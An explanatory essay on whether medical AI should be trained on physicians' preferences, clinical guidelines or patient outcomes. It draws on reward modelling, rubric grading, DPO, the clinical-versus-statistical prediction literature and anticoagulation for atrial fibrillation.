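# Expert preference, clinical guidelines or patient outcomes: what should medical AI be trained to match?

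## What can a medical AI be trained to aim at?

Medical artificial intelligence is software that does part of the work of health care, such as reading scans, predicting the course of an illness, answering patients' questions or proposing a treatment. Much of the newer software runs on large language models, programs that learn to write text from an enormous quantity of human writing. That writing includes textbooks, journal articles and clinical guidelines, so a model gains a good deal of medical knowledge in its first stage of training. How it uses that knowledge depends on a later stage, in which developers decide what counts as a good answer and train the model to give more answers of that kind.

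A medical AI's answer can be good in the sense that physicians approve of it, that it agrees with a published guideline, or that patients who follow it live longer or suffer less than they otherwise would. These standards often coincide, and then a developer hardly needs to choose among them, but sometimes they differ.

### How a model learns from scores

In its first training, a model predicts the next word of a text, and a program corrects it after each prediction. Developers then usually show it examples of questions with suitable answers. The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes one or more answers to a question and each answer gets a score, called the *reward signal*. A program changes the model's internal numbers very slightly to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely and answers like the low-scoring ones less likely, and the process repeats with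 another question. Training pushes the model towards whatever raises the score, whether or not the score captures what the developers intended.

People can supply the scores, but a training run needs far more than a group of physicians could produce by hand. The usual solution is to collect a limited number of comparisons, in which a person chooses between two answers to the same question, and train a second model to predict the choices. The predictions of this *reward model* then serve as the reward signal. A variant, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. Reward models work for almost any kind of question, as *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) points out, but they need human preference data, and it can be hard to see why one answer scored above another.

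A *rubric* makes the reasons for a score visible by listing weighted criteria for one question. For a patient with a racing heartbeat, a rubric might give five points for asking about chest pain and subtract eight for advising the patient to stop a prescribed drug without seeing a clinician. A grader, usually another language model, checks the answer against the criteria, and the result becomes a single number. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) tested two ways of producing that number: adding up the weights, and having the grader give one overall mark after considering all the criteria together. Rubrics allow reinforcement learning on open-ended questions, but according to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), they depend strongly on the quality of the grader.

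*Rubricon* (2026) describes a typical experiment. The researchers took 1,704 prompts from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations with criteria written by physicians. They trained a small language model on 1,204 of the prompts using software-generated rubrics, then tested it on the other 500 using the experts' rubrics. The same grader, also a language model, scored the responses in both training and testing. All the scores were judgements about text, and no patients were involved.

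The last kind of signal, a *verifiable reward*, needs no judge because a program can check the answer against a known result, as it can with a sum or a piece of code. In medicine, the known result may come from the answer key to an exam question or from a simulation. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, Murphy and Saenz (2026) built artificial patients with a hidden condition, gave the model a small penalty for each question it asked, and had a program score the action it finally chose. The check is exact, but it relies on values that the researchers assigned to each action by hand.

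The scoring method does not determine what a model is trained to match. A rubric can contain a physician's opinion or a guideline recommendation. An answer key can record an expert panel's judgment or the result of a patient's later scan, and the reward looks equally "verifiable" in both cases.

### One patient, three targets

A 70-year-old woman has atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm in the upper chambers of the heart, and no other illness. Blood can clot in those chambers, and a clot that travels to the brain causes a stroke. Untreated, atrial fibrillation raises the risk of that kind of stroke about fivefold, according to *Spotlight on the 2024 ESC/EACTS management of atrial fibrillation guidelines* (Rienstra, Tzeis and colleagues, 2024). An anticoagulant, a drag on clotting in the blood, prevents many of these strokes but also makes bleeding more likely. Should she take one?

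If the target is *expert preference*, developers show physicians two answers to a patient's question and reward the model for writing the sort of answer the physicians pick. One answer might advise starting a drug now, and the other might advise waiting and reviewing the patient each year. Developers can also ask physicians whether an answer meets a stated criterion. Both methods need physicians' time, sometimes a lot of it, but no data on how patients fared. The dataset behind one such model, described in *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), contains 7,034 examples in which clinicians corrected rubrics that a language model had drafted.

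Asking many physicians for their preferences cancels out mistakes that differ from one physician to the next, but not a *shared error*, a mistake that most of them make in the same direction. Suppose most physicians overestimate the danger of falls for patients on anticoagulants. In a guidance sheet for clinicians, AC Forum warns against withholding the drugs because of fall risk alone, and estimates that a patient would have to fall 45 to 450 times a year for the risk to outweigh the benefit. A model trained on these physicians' preferences would learn their mistake, and a larger panel would reinforce it.

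With a *guideline-grounded reward*, the developer rewards the model when its answer agrees with a published recommendation. The developer needs the text of the guideline and enough facts about the patient to tell which recommendation applies to her. For atrial fibrillation, this depends on the CHA2DS2-VASc score, which gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes, blood vessel disease, age 65 to 74 and being female, and two each for age 75 or over and for an earlier stroke or similar clot. The woman scores 2, one point for her age and one for her sex. The score is a simple example of a *statistical rule*, a fixed formula that turns recorded facts into a prediction. Since the 1950s, researchers have usually found such rules at least as accurate as *clinical judgement*, in which a clinician weighs the facts informally.

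The treatment recommended for a woman who scores 2 depends on where she lives. In England, *Quality statement 1* from NICE, the national body that issues clinical guidance, has clinicians offer an anticoagulant to anyone who scores 2 or more. The American guideline, summarised for family doctors in Arnold's *Management of Atrial Fibrillation* (2025), recommends the drug for women only from a score of 3, but calls treatment at a lower score reasonable. An earlier American update, in a summary also titled *Management of Atrial Fibrillation*, classed a woman's score of 2 as indeterminate and left treatment to a shared decision. The 2024 European guideline dropped the point for being female, on the grounds that it made no difference to decisions, so she scores 1 there and her physician should "consider" the drug. These recommendations don't flatly contradict one another, but a reward has to be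 a number, and it isn't clear that "offer", "reasonable" and "consider" should get the same one.

An *outcome-grounded reward* depends on what happened to patients, such as whether they had a stroke, bled, or were alive five years later. Waiting years to score each practice answer is impractical, so training has to use existing patient records. These records must link each patient's treatment to later events over a long enough period, and training also needs a way to estimate what would have happened under the other choice. Such training is rare. *Position* (Kaul and Khurshid, 2026) reviews the training data of general-purpose medical models and finds real treatment outcomes only in models built solely from electronic health records, which process sequences of medical events rather than language.

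### Facts, values and manners

When a physician calls an answer to this woman good, the physician is judging more than one thing, and an answer can do well on one and badly on another. One is whether the answer gets the facts right. Her yearly risk of stroke, how much the drug lowers it and how much the drug raises her risk of a serious bleed don't depend on who is asking.

The woman herself is best placed to judge how much a bleed matters compared with a stroke. *Japanese Patients' and Physicians' Preferences for Anticoagulant Use in Atrial Fibrillation* reports an experiment in which 152 patients and 164 physicians chose between treatments with different risks. To the patients, a disabling stroke mattered 2.6 times as much as a major bleed outside the skull and 16 times as much as a lesser bleed. The physicians weighed the risks differently, so a physician who picks the better of two answers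 may well be applying their own weights rather than the patient's. Practical burdens matter too. *Optimal long-term antithrombotic management of atrial fibrillation* describes a questionnaire study in which all the older people preferred an anticoagulant to no treatment for an imaginary patient. 99% still did when the drug carried a 0.1% yearly risk of brain haemorrhage, but only 89% did when it came with a ban on alcohol. The same review cites a study of 260 patients aged 70 to 85, in which about half of those whose preferences favoured an anticoagulant were not taking one.

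A medical AI can also be trained to communicate well, which includes giving explanations the patient can follow, being honest about what nobody knows, and being kind. There is a strong case for having people judge these qualities. Murphy and Saenz compute all their own rewards by formula, but accept that communication and shared decisions may need human judgement. Kaul and Khurshid still regard people as the final arbiters of empathy and social norms, though they object to using clinicians' opinions as the truth about treatments.

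A single score can hide the difference between learning an answer's style and learning to be medically accurate. *Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* (2026) documents this in models that interpret medical images. Physicians' comparisons are expensive, so developers often use a stored reference answer as the "preferred" one in each pair. Models trained this way learned the style of the reference answers, including their length, and became better at telling preferred answers from rejected ones, but their medical accuracy did not improve.

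Training on patient outcomes also requires value judgments. If the reward penalizes both strokes and bleeds, its designers must decide how many bleeds are as bad as one stroke, and patient records do not contain that figure.

### Did the drug work?

If the woman starts treatment, the quickest thing to check is whether she got the prescription. This is a *process measure*, which tracks how well clinicians delivered care rather than how it affected the patient. In the United States, the Merit-based Incentive Payment System (MIPS) ties part of physicians' Medicare payments to such measures. Its *Quality ID #326* measures the share of patients with atrial fibrillation who have a prescription for an anticoagulant, and an entry in the current medication list is enough. The result does not depend on whether patients take the tablets or have a stroke. The woman herself would not be counted, because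 the measure excludes women with a documented score of 2 or less. It also makes an exception for patients who prefer not to take the drug, so that following their values is not recorded as bad care. NICE measures both the share of eligible patients who receive an anticoagulant and the rate of strokes.

Suppose also that her drug is warfarin, the older type. Her clinic will regularly test her blood's INR, a measure of how slowly it clots, and try to keep it between 2 and 3. Arnold notes that warfarin is beneficial only if the INR is in the target range more than 70% of the time. The INR is a *surrogate endpoint*, a measurement that stands in for the outcome she cares about. It is useful as a reward because it is available in days, whereas a stroke may take years or never happen. But she can still have a stroke or a serious bleed with a perfect INR.

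If she goes a year without a stroke, the drug may not be the reason. According to the American guideline, women with her score have a yearly stroke risk of between 1% and 2%, so 98 or 99 out of a hundred such women would have had no stroke that year even without treatment. What would have happened to her without the tablets is the *counterfactual outcome*, which nobody, including her physician, will ever observe. Kaul and Khurshid see this as one reason clinicians can learn only so much about treatment from experience alone.

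Comparing treated with untreated patients helps only partly, because the two groups may differ in other ways. If physicians tend to withhold anticoagulants from frail patients, the untreated group will do worse because of its frailty, and the drug will look better than it is. This distortion is called *confounding*, and it occurs when something affects both the choice of treatment and the result. A randomised trial addresses it by assigning the drug at random.

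### An older version of the dispute

Medicine had much the same argument in the 1990s. *Evidence-Based Medicine* (Evidence-Based Medicine Working Group, 1992), the paper that made that phrase widely known, describes a 43-year-old man who has just had his first seizure and wants to know whether he will have another. In the old way of doing things, a senior colleague tells the junior doctor treating him that the risk is high, without giving a figure, and she passes this on. In the new way, she searches the literature, which takes half an hour and costs $2.68, and finds one relevant study among 25 articles. She can then tell him that the risk is between 43% and 51% in the first year and probably under 20% once he has gone 18 months without a seizure.

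The Working Group wanted physicians to put much less weight on authority and to judge the evidence for themselves. The ranking of evidence had already begun, and *Citation classics in general medical journals* traces it to a Canadian task force of 1979. The early hierarchies placed randomised trials and systematic reviews at the top and expert opinion at the bottom. *History of Medicine* (2013) counts two article titles that used the phrase "evidence-based medicine" in 1992 and more than 1,000 articles by 1997.

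Many physicians disliked evidence-based medicine, some calling it cookbook medicine and others a tool for cost cutters. In *Evidence based medicine*, Sackett, Rosenberg and colleagues (1996) replied that it had always meant combining research with a clinician's expertise and the patient's own choices, and that someone must still decide whether a guideline fits the individual patient. They did hold that the randomised trial was the gold standard for judging whether a treatment does more good than harm. The Working Group also conceded that it had no proof that patients of evidence-based physicians were healthier, and it did not expect anyone to run the long trials that could provide that proof.

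Kaul and Khurshid argue that medical AI is now repeating two mistakes that medicine tried to correct in that decade, the reliance on opinion and the fixation on surrogate endpoints. The parallel may not be exact, but developers face a harder choice than physicians did. A physician can weigh a trial, a guideline and a hunch afresh for each patient, while a developer has to do much of that weighing in advance, in a reward signal that will shape the model's answers to everyone. Developers must decide whether that signal should come from physicians' preferences, guidelines or patient outcomes, and for which questions one of these should give way to another.

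## How often do statistical rules beat clinicians, and why?

The question of how far to trust expert opinion is older than medical AI. Psychologists have studied it by having a clinician and a formula make predictions about the same people, such as who will recover, and checking which was right more often. The results bear directly on whether a model should learn from physicians' opinions or from patient outcomes.

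### From parole boards to meta-analyses

In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 offenders paroled in Illinois. He took 21 facts that experts considered relevant, such as age, type of offence and whether the man had held a job, and counted how many were in each man's favour. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reports that only one of the 68 men with 16 or more favourable facts committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Recht also gives results for two of the prison psychiatrists who made predictions. Their predictions that a man would keep his parole were right 85% and 80% of the time, compared with 86% for the count. Their predictions of a violation were right 30% and 51% of the time, compared with 51% for the count. The psychiatrists also left many cases undecided, according to Grove and Meehl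 (1996) in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, while the count gave a prediction for every man.

In a comparison closer to medicine, published in 1941, Wittman tested a scale against psychiatrists' forecasts of how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. The scale had 30 items from the patient's history and psychiatric examination, some of them plain facts and others quite speculative judgements about character. The weights came from a reading of earlier studies and were not fitted to these patients. In the results Grove and Meehl give for 343 patients, the scale correctly predicted 90% of the remissions and 85% of the cases with no improvement, compared with 52% and 49% for the hospital's psychiatrists. The psychiatrists did worse even though their forecasts had probably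 influenced the staff meeting that later judged how each patient had done.

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl gathered about 20 such studies. He asked how to combine information once it has been collected, a narrower question than many readers took it to be. He left open what kind of information to collect, since a formula can include a nurse's note that a patient seems withdrawn and a clinician can weigh a test score informally. By Meehl's count, the formula did at least as well as the clinicians in all but one study, and a later check of that study's statistics changed its result to a tie.

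Many clinicians were appalled, and they and their critics ran many more comparisons. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled the results of 136 studies in a meta-analysis. The studies covered medical and psychiatric diagnosis, the course of illness, the results of treatment, success at college or work, and crime. In each study, clinicians and formula made predictions about the same people. The formula never had information that the clinicians lacked, and in most studies the clinicians had more. Grove and Meehl, who described the project before it was published, counted a study as a win only if the gap was about as large as that between 60% and 50% correct. By that standard, the formula won 64 studies, the clinicians won eight, and 64 were too close to call.

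On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. In other analyses of the same studies, formulas clearly outperformed clinicians in 33% to 47% of studies, and clinicians clearly outperformed formulas in 6% to 16%. Neither the type of judge nor their experience made a real difference. Clinicians did relatively worse when the data included an interview, even though reading people is supposed to be their strength. The eight studies in which clinicians did better had nothing obvious in common, which suggests that some of those results were due to chance.

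Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) analysed 67 studies of predictions by mental health practitioners and got much the same answer. In their most stringent sample, of 48 comparisons, statistical methods were 13% more accurate. According to Recht, 52% of those comparisons favoured the statistical method, 38% were about equal and 10% favoured the clinician.

Formulas beat experts roughly half the time and hardly ever lose, so the popular claim that formulas beat experts is only about half right. Grove and Meehl would also favor the formula when the two tie, because it is usually cheaper. That argument is fair for parole hearings but weaker in a hospital, where a physician has to see the patient anyway.

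### Copying the clinician

Often nobody has recorded the outcomes needed to fit a formula. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested the odd alternative of fitting the formula to the clinician's own judgements and then using it instead of the clinician.

The data came from 861 psychiatric patients at seven hospitals and clinics, each with 11 scores from the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists used only these scores to rate how likely each patient was to have a psychosis rather than a neurosis, an old term for milder conditions such as persistent anxiety. Goldberg then calculated 11 weights for each psychologist, so that the weighted sum of a patient's scores came as close as possible to that psychologist's rating. He did not use the patients' actual diagnoses in this step.

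Goldberg measured accuracy by the correlation between predictions and diagnoses, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they match perfectly. For 25 of the 29 psychologists, the copy predicted the diagnoses better than the psychologist had. The average correlation was .28 for the psychologists and .31 for their copies. The gain is small but surprising, because each copy was built only from its psychologist's own judgments. The copies also did better on new patients. Those fitted to a tenth of the cases beat their psychologists 72% of the time on the rest.

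This is because clinicians are inconsistent. They get tired, bored or distracted, and may rate the same profile differently on two occasions, while the formula applies their usual weights every time. Goldberg's equations show the size of the effect. The typical psychologist's copy correlated .68 with the best possible weighted sum, which correlated .46 with the diagnoses. Multiplying the two gives .31, the accuracy of the copy. The psychologist's actual ratings correlated only .77 with the copy, because other things besides the weights affected them, and this reduces .31 to about .24. Some of those other things were real insights that a weighted sum can't express, but they added back nearly .05, less than the roughly .07 lost through inconsistency, which gives the observed .28 within rounding.

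Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists worked better still, with a correlation of .35. A copy of that average scored .33, presumably because averaging had already cancelled most of the inconsistency that copying removes. But weights fitted to the diagnoses themselves reached .46. Even a formula that added three of the scores and subtracted two others reached .44, which was better than the best psychologist. Goldberg quotes a warning from the psychologists Cronbach and Gleser that helps explain why the copy did worse than these formulas. If the judges share misconceptions about what some piece of information is worth, a copy of them will have those misconceptions too. Averaging doesn't remove this shared error either.

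*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) lists Goldberg's result alongside four others. The table gives the correlation between each method's predictions and the true answer. For "random weights", Dawes and his colleague Corrigan fixed the direction in which each fact should count, drew its weight at random, and averaged the results of 10,000 such formulas. For "equal weights", they put all the facts on a common scale and added them up.

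| What was to be predicted | Judge | Copy of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to outcomes, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Graduate students' grades, judges in Illinois | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| The same grades, judges in Oregon | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 |
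| Values the experimenters gave to ellipses | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 | not given |

In the four studies with complete figures, copying the judge raised the correlation by .08 on average, and fitting the weights to outcomes raised it by .20. Both methods remove the expert's inconsistency, but fitting to outcomes also corrects the expert's misjudgment of how much each fact matters. On this evidence, that misjudgment was a bigger problem than the inconsistency.

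However, these results don't show that outcomes are all that matter. Equal weights, which use no outcome data, did as well on average as the fitted weights, and even the random weights did better than the copies in three of the five rows. Dawes had already argued in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972) that random linear models are superior to real judges. These results are possible because the exact weights make surprisingly little difference as long as every fact counts in the right direction. For example, if two facts are unrelated and equally variable, a total that counts the first double still correlates .80 with a total that counts the second double.

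The number of cases matters too. Fitted weights were clearly best for the 861 psychiatric patients, with 78 patients per score. Equal weights did better for the grades, where there were ten facts about each of 90 students, or only nine students per fact. Dawes's rule of thumb is that a developer may need as many as 15 or 20 cases with known outcomes per fact before fitted weights beat equal ones. With fewer cases, simply adding up the facts that experts consider important may work better.

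Experts contribute something essential because they know which facts to look at and whether each is a good or bad sign. Dawes's best illustration is a study by Einhorn (1972) of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. Expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients, recorded several features of each biopsy, and then rated the overall severity of the disease. All the patients later died. The overall ratings had practically no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the features the same doctors had recorded did predict survival.

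Dawes knew of one published exception to the finding that statistical copies of experts outperform the experts themselves. Libby (1976) asked 43 bank loan officers to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt, and they were right 74% of the time, against 72% for their copies. Goldberg then put Libby's skewed financial ratios on a more suitable scale, and the copies did better than the officers. Dawes also pointed out that the ratio of assets to liabilities alone correctly classified 80% of the firms.

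### Is a reward model a copy of the judge?

A reward model trained on physicians' choices resembles Goldberg's copies because it too learns only from the experts' verdicts. Like them, it should smooth out inconsistencies caused by tiredness or carelessness but keep any error the physicians share. Reward models usually learn from a whole panel, so the closest comparison is with Goldberg's copy of the psychologists' averaged judgments. That copy was slightly worse than the panel, and its main advantage was that it could be used without assembling the panel again.

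A reward model resembles Goldberg's formulas only in part. Each formula had 11 weights, too few to reproduce a psychologist's lapses, so copying the ratings removed some of their errors. A reward model can have billions of weights and processes whole texts, so it can pick up patterns unrelated to the patient, such as favoring long answers. The psychologists were also estimating something with a definite answer on file, whereas a physician's preference between two answers partly reflects the physician's values and preferred tone. Training repeatedly adjusts a language model's answers to get better scores from the reward model, but no patient kept rewriting a questionnaire to get a better score from Goldberg's formulas. A small error in the reward model can therefore matter far more than a small error in one of Goldberg's weights.

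Einhorn's results suggest using expert opinion differently. Physicians could list what a good answer has to take into account, as they do when they write a rubric, and outcome data could then determine how much each item counts. This would use experts for what they did well in these studies. But it requires someone to have linked the items to outcomes, and the points in a rubric normally come from opinion too.

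### Why the scoring favours the rule

Particular clinicians lose to particular formulas because they are inconsistent and weigh information badly. Recht's explanation is more general: the formula wins almost by definition because of how the comparison is set up.

Recht begins by defining those terms. The question must have only a few possible answers, such as whether a patient will return to hospital within a month. The clinician and the rule must use the same facts, in a form that a computer can process. Each prediction gets a score once the outcome is known, and the clinician or rule with the better average wins. Meehl accepted all of these terms and thought clinicians were indispensable for open-ended questions.

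In a hypothetical example, a hospital is about to discharge 200 patients, and its records show only whether each one lives alone. Of the 100 who live alone, 70 will return within a month, as will 20 of the other 100. A predictor with only this fact has no basis for treating two patients in the same group differently, so it can only choose what to predict for each group. The most accurate policy is to predict that everyone who lives alone will return and that no one else will. This is correct for 70 patients in the first group and 80 in the second, or 75% overall.

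Suppose a clinician follows this policy except for 20 of the patients who live alone, who look as if they will manage. If the clinician's hunch is worthless, only six of those 20 will stay out of hospital, in line with the group as a whole. The clinician will have predicted six of the 20 outcomes correctly, where the rule would have predicted 14, and the overall score will fall to 71%. To match the rule, the clinician's predictions would have to be correct for ten of the 20.

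The same thing happens if the predictions are probabilities. These are often scored with the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and what happened, with a return counting as 1 and no return as 0. Lower scores are better, and a group's average score is lowest when the forecast equals the group's own rate of return. For the patients who live alone, that forecast is 70%, which gives an average of .7 × .3² + .3 × .7², or .21. Forecasts of 90% and 50% both give .25.

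Recht's proof works for any number of groups and any way of scoring. The average score is a sum over groups of patients with identical records, and within each group the best prediction depends only on how often the event happened. Nobody knows the future rates, but if the future resembles the past, last year's rates are a good guess, and a statistical rule finds them by counting past cases. Recht calls this *metrical determinism*, meaning that the choice of measure determines the best method.

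This argument limits how well anyone can predict from the recorded facts alone. It doesn't show that a given formula gets near that limit, since with many facts each group becomes tiny and its rate unreliable. The limit also doesn't apply to clinicians who have additional information, as they did in most of the studies that Grove and colleagues combined. Those clinicians could in principle have beaten the best possible rule. The argument therefore can't explain the empirical finding that they rarely did, which requires something like Dawes's account of how badly people combine information.

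For medical AI, the most useful part of the argument may be that it applies to any measure. Training on survival is the natural choice if developers judge a model by average patient survival. But if they judge it by whether physicians approve of its answers, the natural choice is to train it to predict that approval, and training on survival could even lower its score. Developers therefore can't use physicians' ratings alone to test whether those ratings were the right thing to train on.

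The old studies are a useful guide only where these conditions hold. Predicting readmission fits them well, but a conversation with a frightened patient about whether to have an operation has no short list of possible answers, and much of what makes it go well is never recorded. Recht notes that language models can now process the free text in health records, which lets rules use many more facts. That makes the condition on data easier to meet, but not the one on outcomes. Recht also objects to relying on the average, because the effect on the individual matters more to the person concerned than the average effect, and would not let a statistical rule make the final decision.

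### The broken leg

Meehl himself gave a good argument for letting clinicians overrule a statistical formula. If a formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night, but we then learn that the professor has just broken a leg and is in a hip cast, we should abandon that estimate. Researchers can't build every such event into a formula, because each is rare, but together these events may affect quite a lot of people.

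Grove and Meehl accept the example but deny that it helps clinicians much. They divide the cases into those where the clinician agrees with the formula and those where the clinician overrides it. When the two agree, they have the same success rate, so clinicians would do better overall if their overrides were usually right. The studies show that clinicians don't do better, so their overrides must tend to be wrong. Grove and Meehl think clinicians miss this because they remember the times they would have corrected a wrong prediction and forget the times they would have spoiled a correct one.

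Experience can also mislead clinicians when their expectations affect the outcome. Dawes gives the example of a waiter who expects certain customers to tip badly, neglects them, receives a bad tip and feels like a good judge of character. A physician who expects a patient to do badly, and therefore tries less hard, could have that expectation confirmed in much the same way.

Most disagreements between clinician and formula probably aren't "broken leg" cases, in which the clinician knows a decisive fact that the formula leaves out. They arise because the clinician weights the ordinary facts wrongly or inconsistently. But Grove and Meehl acknowledge that a few excellent overrides could be hidden among many poor ones, in which case a ban on overriding would do harm. They advise overriding rarely and only on strong grounds, though they knew of no study that had tested whether this works.

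The broken leg is such a strong case because both the fact and its consequence are beyond doubt. Medicine probably has more facts like this than the prediction of grades or parole does. The 70-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation scores 2 on the stroke scale whether or not she had a brain haemorrhage last week, because the scale has no item for it, and no sensible physician would start an anticoagulant based on the score alone. A hunch that she seems frail and might fall is a weaker reason to override the score, because the hunch is less certain and what follows from it is much less certain. A medical AI that learns mainly from average outcomes needs some way to handle exceptions like the haemorrhage, and physicians are an obvious source for a list of them.

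### Diagnosis at the bedside

Much of the evidence for statistical rules comes from psychology, and in several of the best-known studies the outcome being predicted was itself an expert opinion. Goldberg's psychologists tried to match a diagnosis that other clinicians had made with more information. Professors rated Dawes's graduate students, and a staff meeting decided which of Wittman's patients had improved. The formulas did better on these measures, but the measures were closer to agreement with better-informed experts than to survival.

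Medical diagnosis offers a harder test, because a scan or a laboratory culture can often show who was right. Sanders, Doust and Glasziou (2015), in *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules*, found 31 studies in which clinicians and a statistical rule assessed the same patients, for 13 conditions ranging from blood clots to broken ankles. They compared how many patients each method cleared as free of the disease and how many of those patients actually had it. A rule is plainly better if it clears more patients and misses fewer cases, but no rule did both in any of the 46 comparisons.

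In 36 of the 46 comparisons, the rule and the clinicians missed about the same share of cases, and in nine of those 36 the rule cleared more people. The rule missed more cases in eight comparisons and fewer in only two, and in both of those it also raised more false alarms. Meehl's followers describe a much better record for statistical rules.

Sanders and colleagues think that most of the differences between clinicians and rules arise from where each sets the threshold. In one of their studies, of 8,138 emergency patients with a suspected clot in the lungs, clinicians cleared the 67% to whom they gave less than a 15% chance of a clot, and 3.0% of those cleared had one. A rule called PERC cleared only 24% of the patients, of whom 1.3% had a clot. The rule is more cautious, but whether it is better depends on how many unnecessary scans are acceptable for each clot found. When clinicians and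 a rule use the same threshold, their results can be almost identical. In a study of 7,940 similar patients, clinicians cleared 68%, of whom 3.1% had a clot, and another rule, the Wells score, cleared 69%, of whom 3.2% had one.

Clinicians may have done so much better here than in the older contests partly because they had the patient in front of them and could notice things that no rule records. In many of the studies they also filled in a structured form before giving their opinion, which may have made them more systematic than usual. The review also included only rules that researchers had tested on patients other than those used to develop them, which is fair but tends to make any rule look worse.

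The evidence is weak, though, in both directions. Sanders and colleagues judged 27 of the 31 studies to have a high or unclear risk of bias on at least two counts. Some flaws probably helped the rules. For example, researchers sometimes worked out a rule's answer afterwards, when they may already have known the diagnosis. Other flaws helped the clinicians. In two of the three studies of ankle and foot injuries, clinicians seemed able to spare more patients an X-ray than the Ottawa rules, a checklist for deciding who needs one. But the clinicians probably knew that patients would or could get an X-ray anyway, so it was easy to say that one wasn't necessary. In a randomised trial in France, where the decision was real, physicians who relied on their own judgement X-rayed 99.6% of patients, compared with 79% for those who used the rules. Physicians' stated opinions can evidently differ a lot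 from their behaviour, and expert preference data record the opinions.

### From prediction to treatment

Nearly all these contests were about prediction, whereas a medical AI that recommends treatment is supposed to change what happens. Clinicians raised this objection long ago, saying that their job was to alter the future, not to forecast it. Grove and Meehl reply that anyone who chooses a treatment is making a prediction, whether or not they think of it as one, because they expect the treatment to make a good result more likely than the alternatives would, including doing nothing.

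The reply is correct, but it makes the task harder than it was in most of the studies. Choosing between two treatments requires a prediction for the same patient under each of them. A formula fitted to ordinary records predicts how patients fare under the treatment they received. Wittman's scale was good at picking out the people who would recover after electroshock therapy, but it didn't estimate how many of them would have recovered without it. A scale of this kind ranks a patient with a 90% chance of remission either way above one whose chance rises from 10% to 40% with treatment, even though only the second stands to benefit. More records of the same sort don't solve this, because they also lack the outcome each patient would have had under the other treatment.

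A rule can also predict well without helping patients, if physicians ignore it or have no effective treatment to offer. The direct way to test whether a rule helps is to randomise patients to care with or without it. In *Systematic review of the effects of care provided*, Sanders, Rathbone and colleagues (2017) found 27 such trials, covering diagnostic rules for 14 conditions. The main outcome in most trials was a management decision, and most had a high or uncertain risk of bias on at least three of the six criteria the reviewers checked.

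## What does a model learn from physicians' preferences?

Training a model on patient outcomes requires records of what happened to patients, and no such records exist for most questions people ask a medical chatbot. But a physician can nearly always say which of two answers is better. Developers turn these judgments into a training signal in several ways, and the method they choose affects what the model learns.

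### From choices to scores

MedArena, a website for licensed clinicians, collects the simplest form of preference data. A clinician enters a question, reads answers from two randomly chosen language models, and picks one, calls a tie or rejects both. In *MedArena*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,571 of these verdicts from 357 clinicians. Half of the verdicts took less than 55 seconds.

To turn the verdicts into a ranking, they used the Bradley–Terry model, which *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) traces to a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry. The model gives each competitor a score and assumes that the chance of A beating B depends only on the gap between their scores:

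P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. A gap of 1 makes it 73%, and a gap of 2 makes it 88%. A program then searches for the scores that make the observed choices most probable.

Wu and colleagues scored whole language models. A reward model is a neural network that takes in a question and an answer and gives that answer a score, even if no physician has seen it. For each comparison, training uses the same formula as Wu and colleagues to convert the gap between the two answers' scores into the probability of the choice the physician made. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the network scored the preferred answer 1 point higher, the probability is 0.73 and the penalty is 0.31. If it scored that answer 1 point lower, the probability is 0.27 and the penalty is 1.31. Training adjusts the network to make the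 penalties smaller.

Only the gap between two answers' scores has meaning in this system. The size of the gap depends on how predictably physicians choose one answer over the other, not on how much the choice matters to the patient. If 95% of physicians prefer the clearer of two equally correct answers, the gap that fits is 2.9. If, on another question, only 60% notice a dangerous dose in one answer and choose the safer one, the gap is 0.4. The reward for clarity is then about seven times the reward for avoiding the dangerous dose.

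Formatting affects clinicians' choices. Wu and colleagues found that answers were more likely to win if they had more bold text and less likely to win if they had more lists. Winning answers were also longer, with a median of 4,386 characters against 3,804, but length had no clear effect after controlling for formatting and for which model wrote the answer. The ranking of the models barely changed after these corrections, so formatting wasn't the main thing clinicians responded to. But clinicians gave reasons for only 153 verdicts. About a third of the reasons concerned depth and detail, and about a fifth concerned accuracy. Wu and colleagues warn that clinicians may favour persuasive but wrong answers, and 55 seconds leaves little time to look anything up.

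### Skipping the reward model

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, can do without a reward model because of a piece of algebra. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the original language model. Under that penalty, the best possible new model multiplies the original probability of each answer by a factor that depends on the answer's reward. Solving for the reward gives a constant, β, times the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one, plus a term that is the same for every answer to the question. Bradley–Terry needs only the gap between two rewards, so the common term cancels:

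reward gap = β × [ln(new ÷ old probability of the preferred answer) − ln(new ÷ old probability of the rejected answer)]

The language model's own probabilities can therefore replace the reward. Suppose β is 0.1 and the model has become 20 times as likely to write the preferred answer and half as likely to write the rejected one. The reward gap between the two answers is then 0.37, which corresponds to a 59% chance that a physician would choose the preferred answer. If physicians choose it more often than that, training will keep pushing the two probabilities apart.

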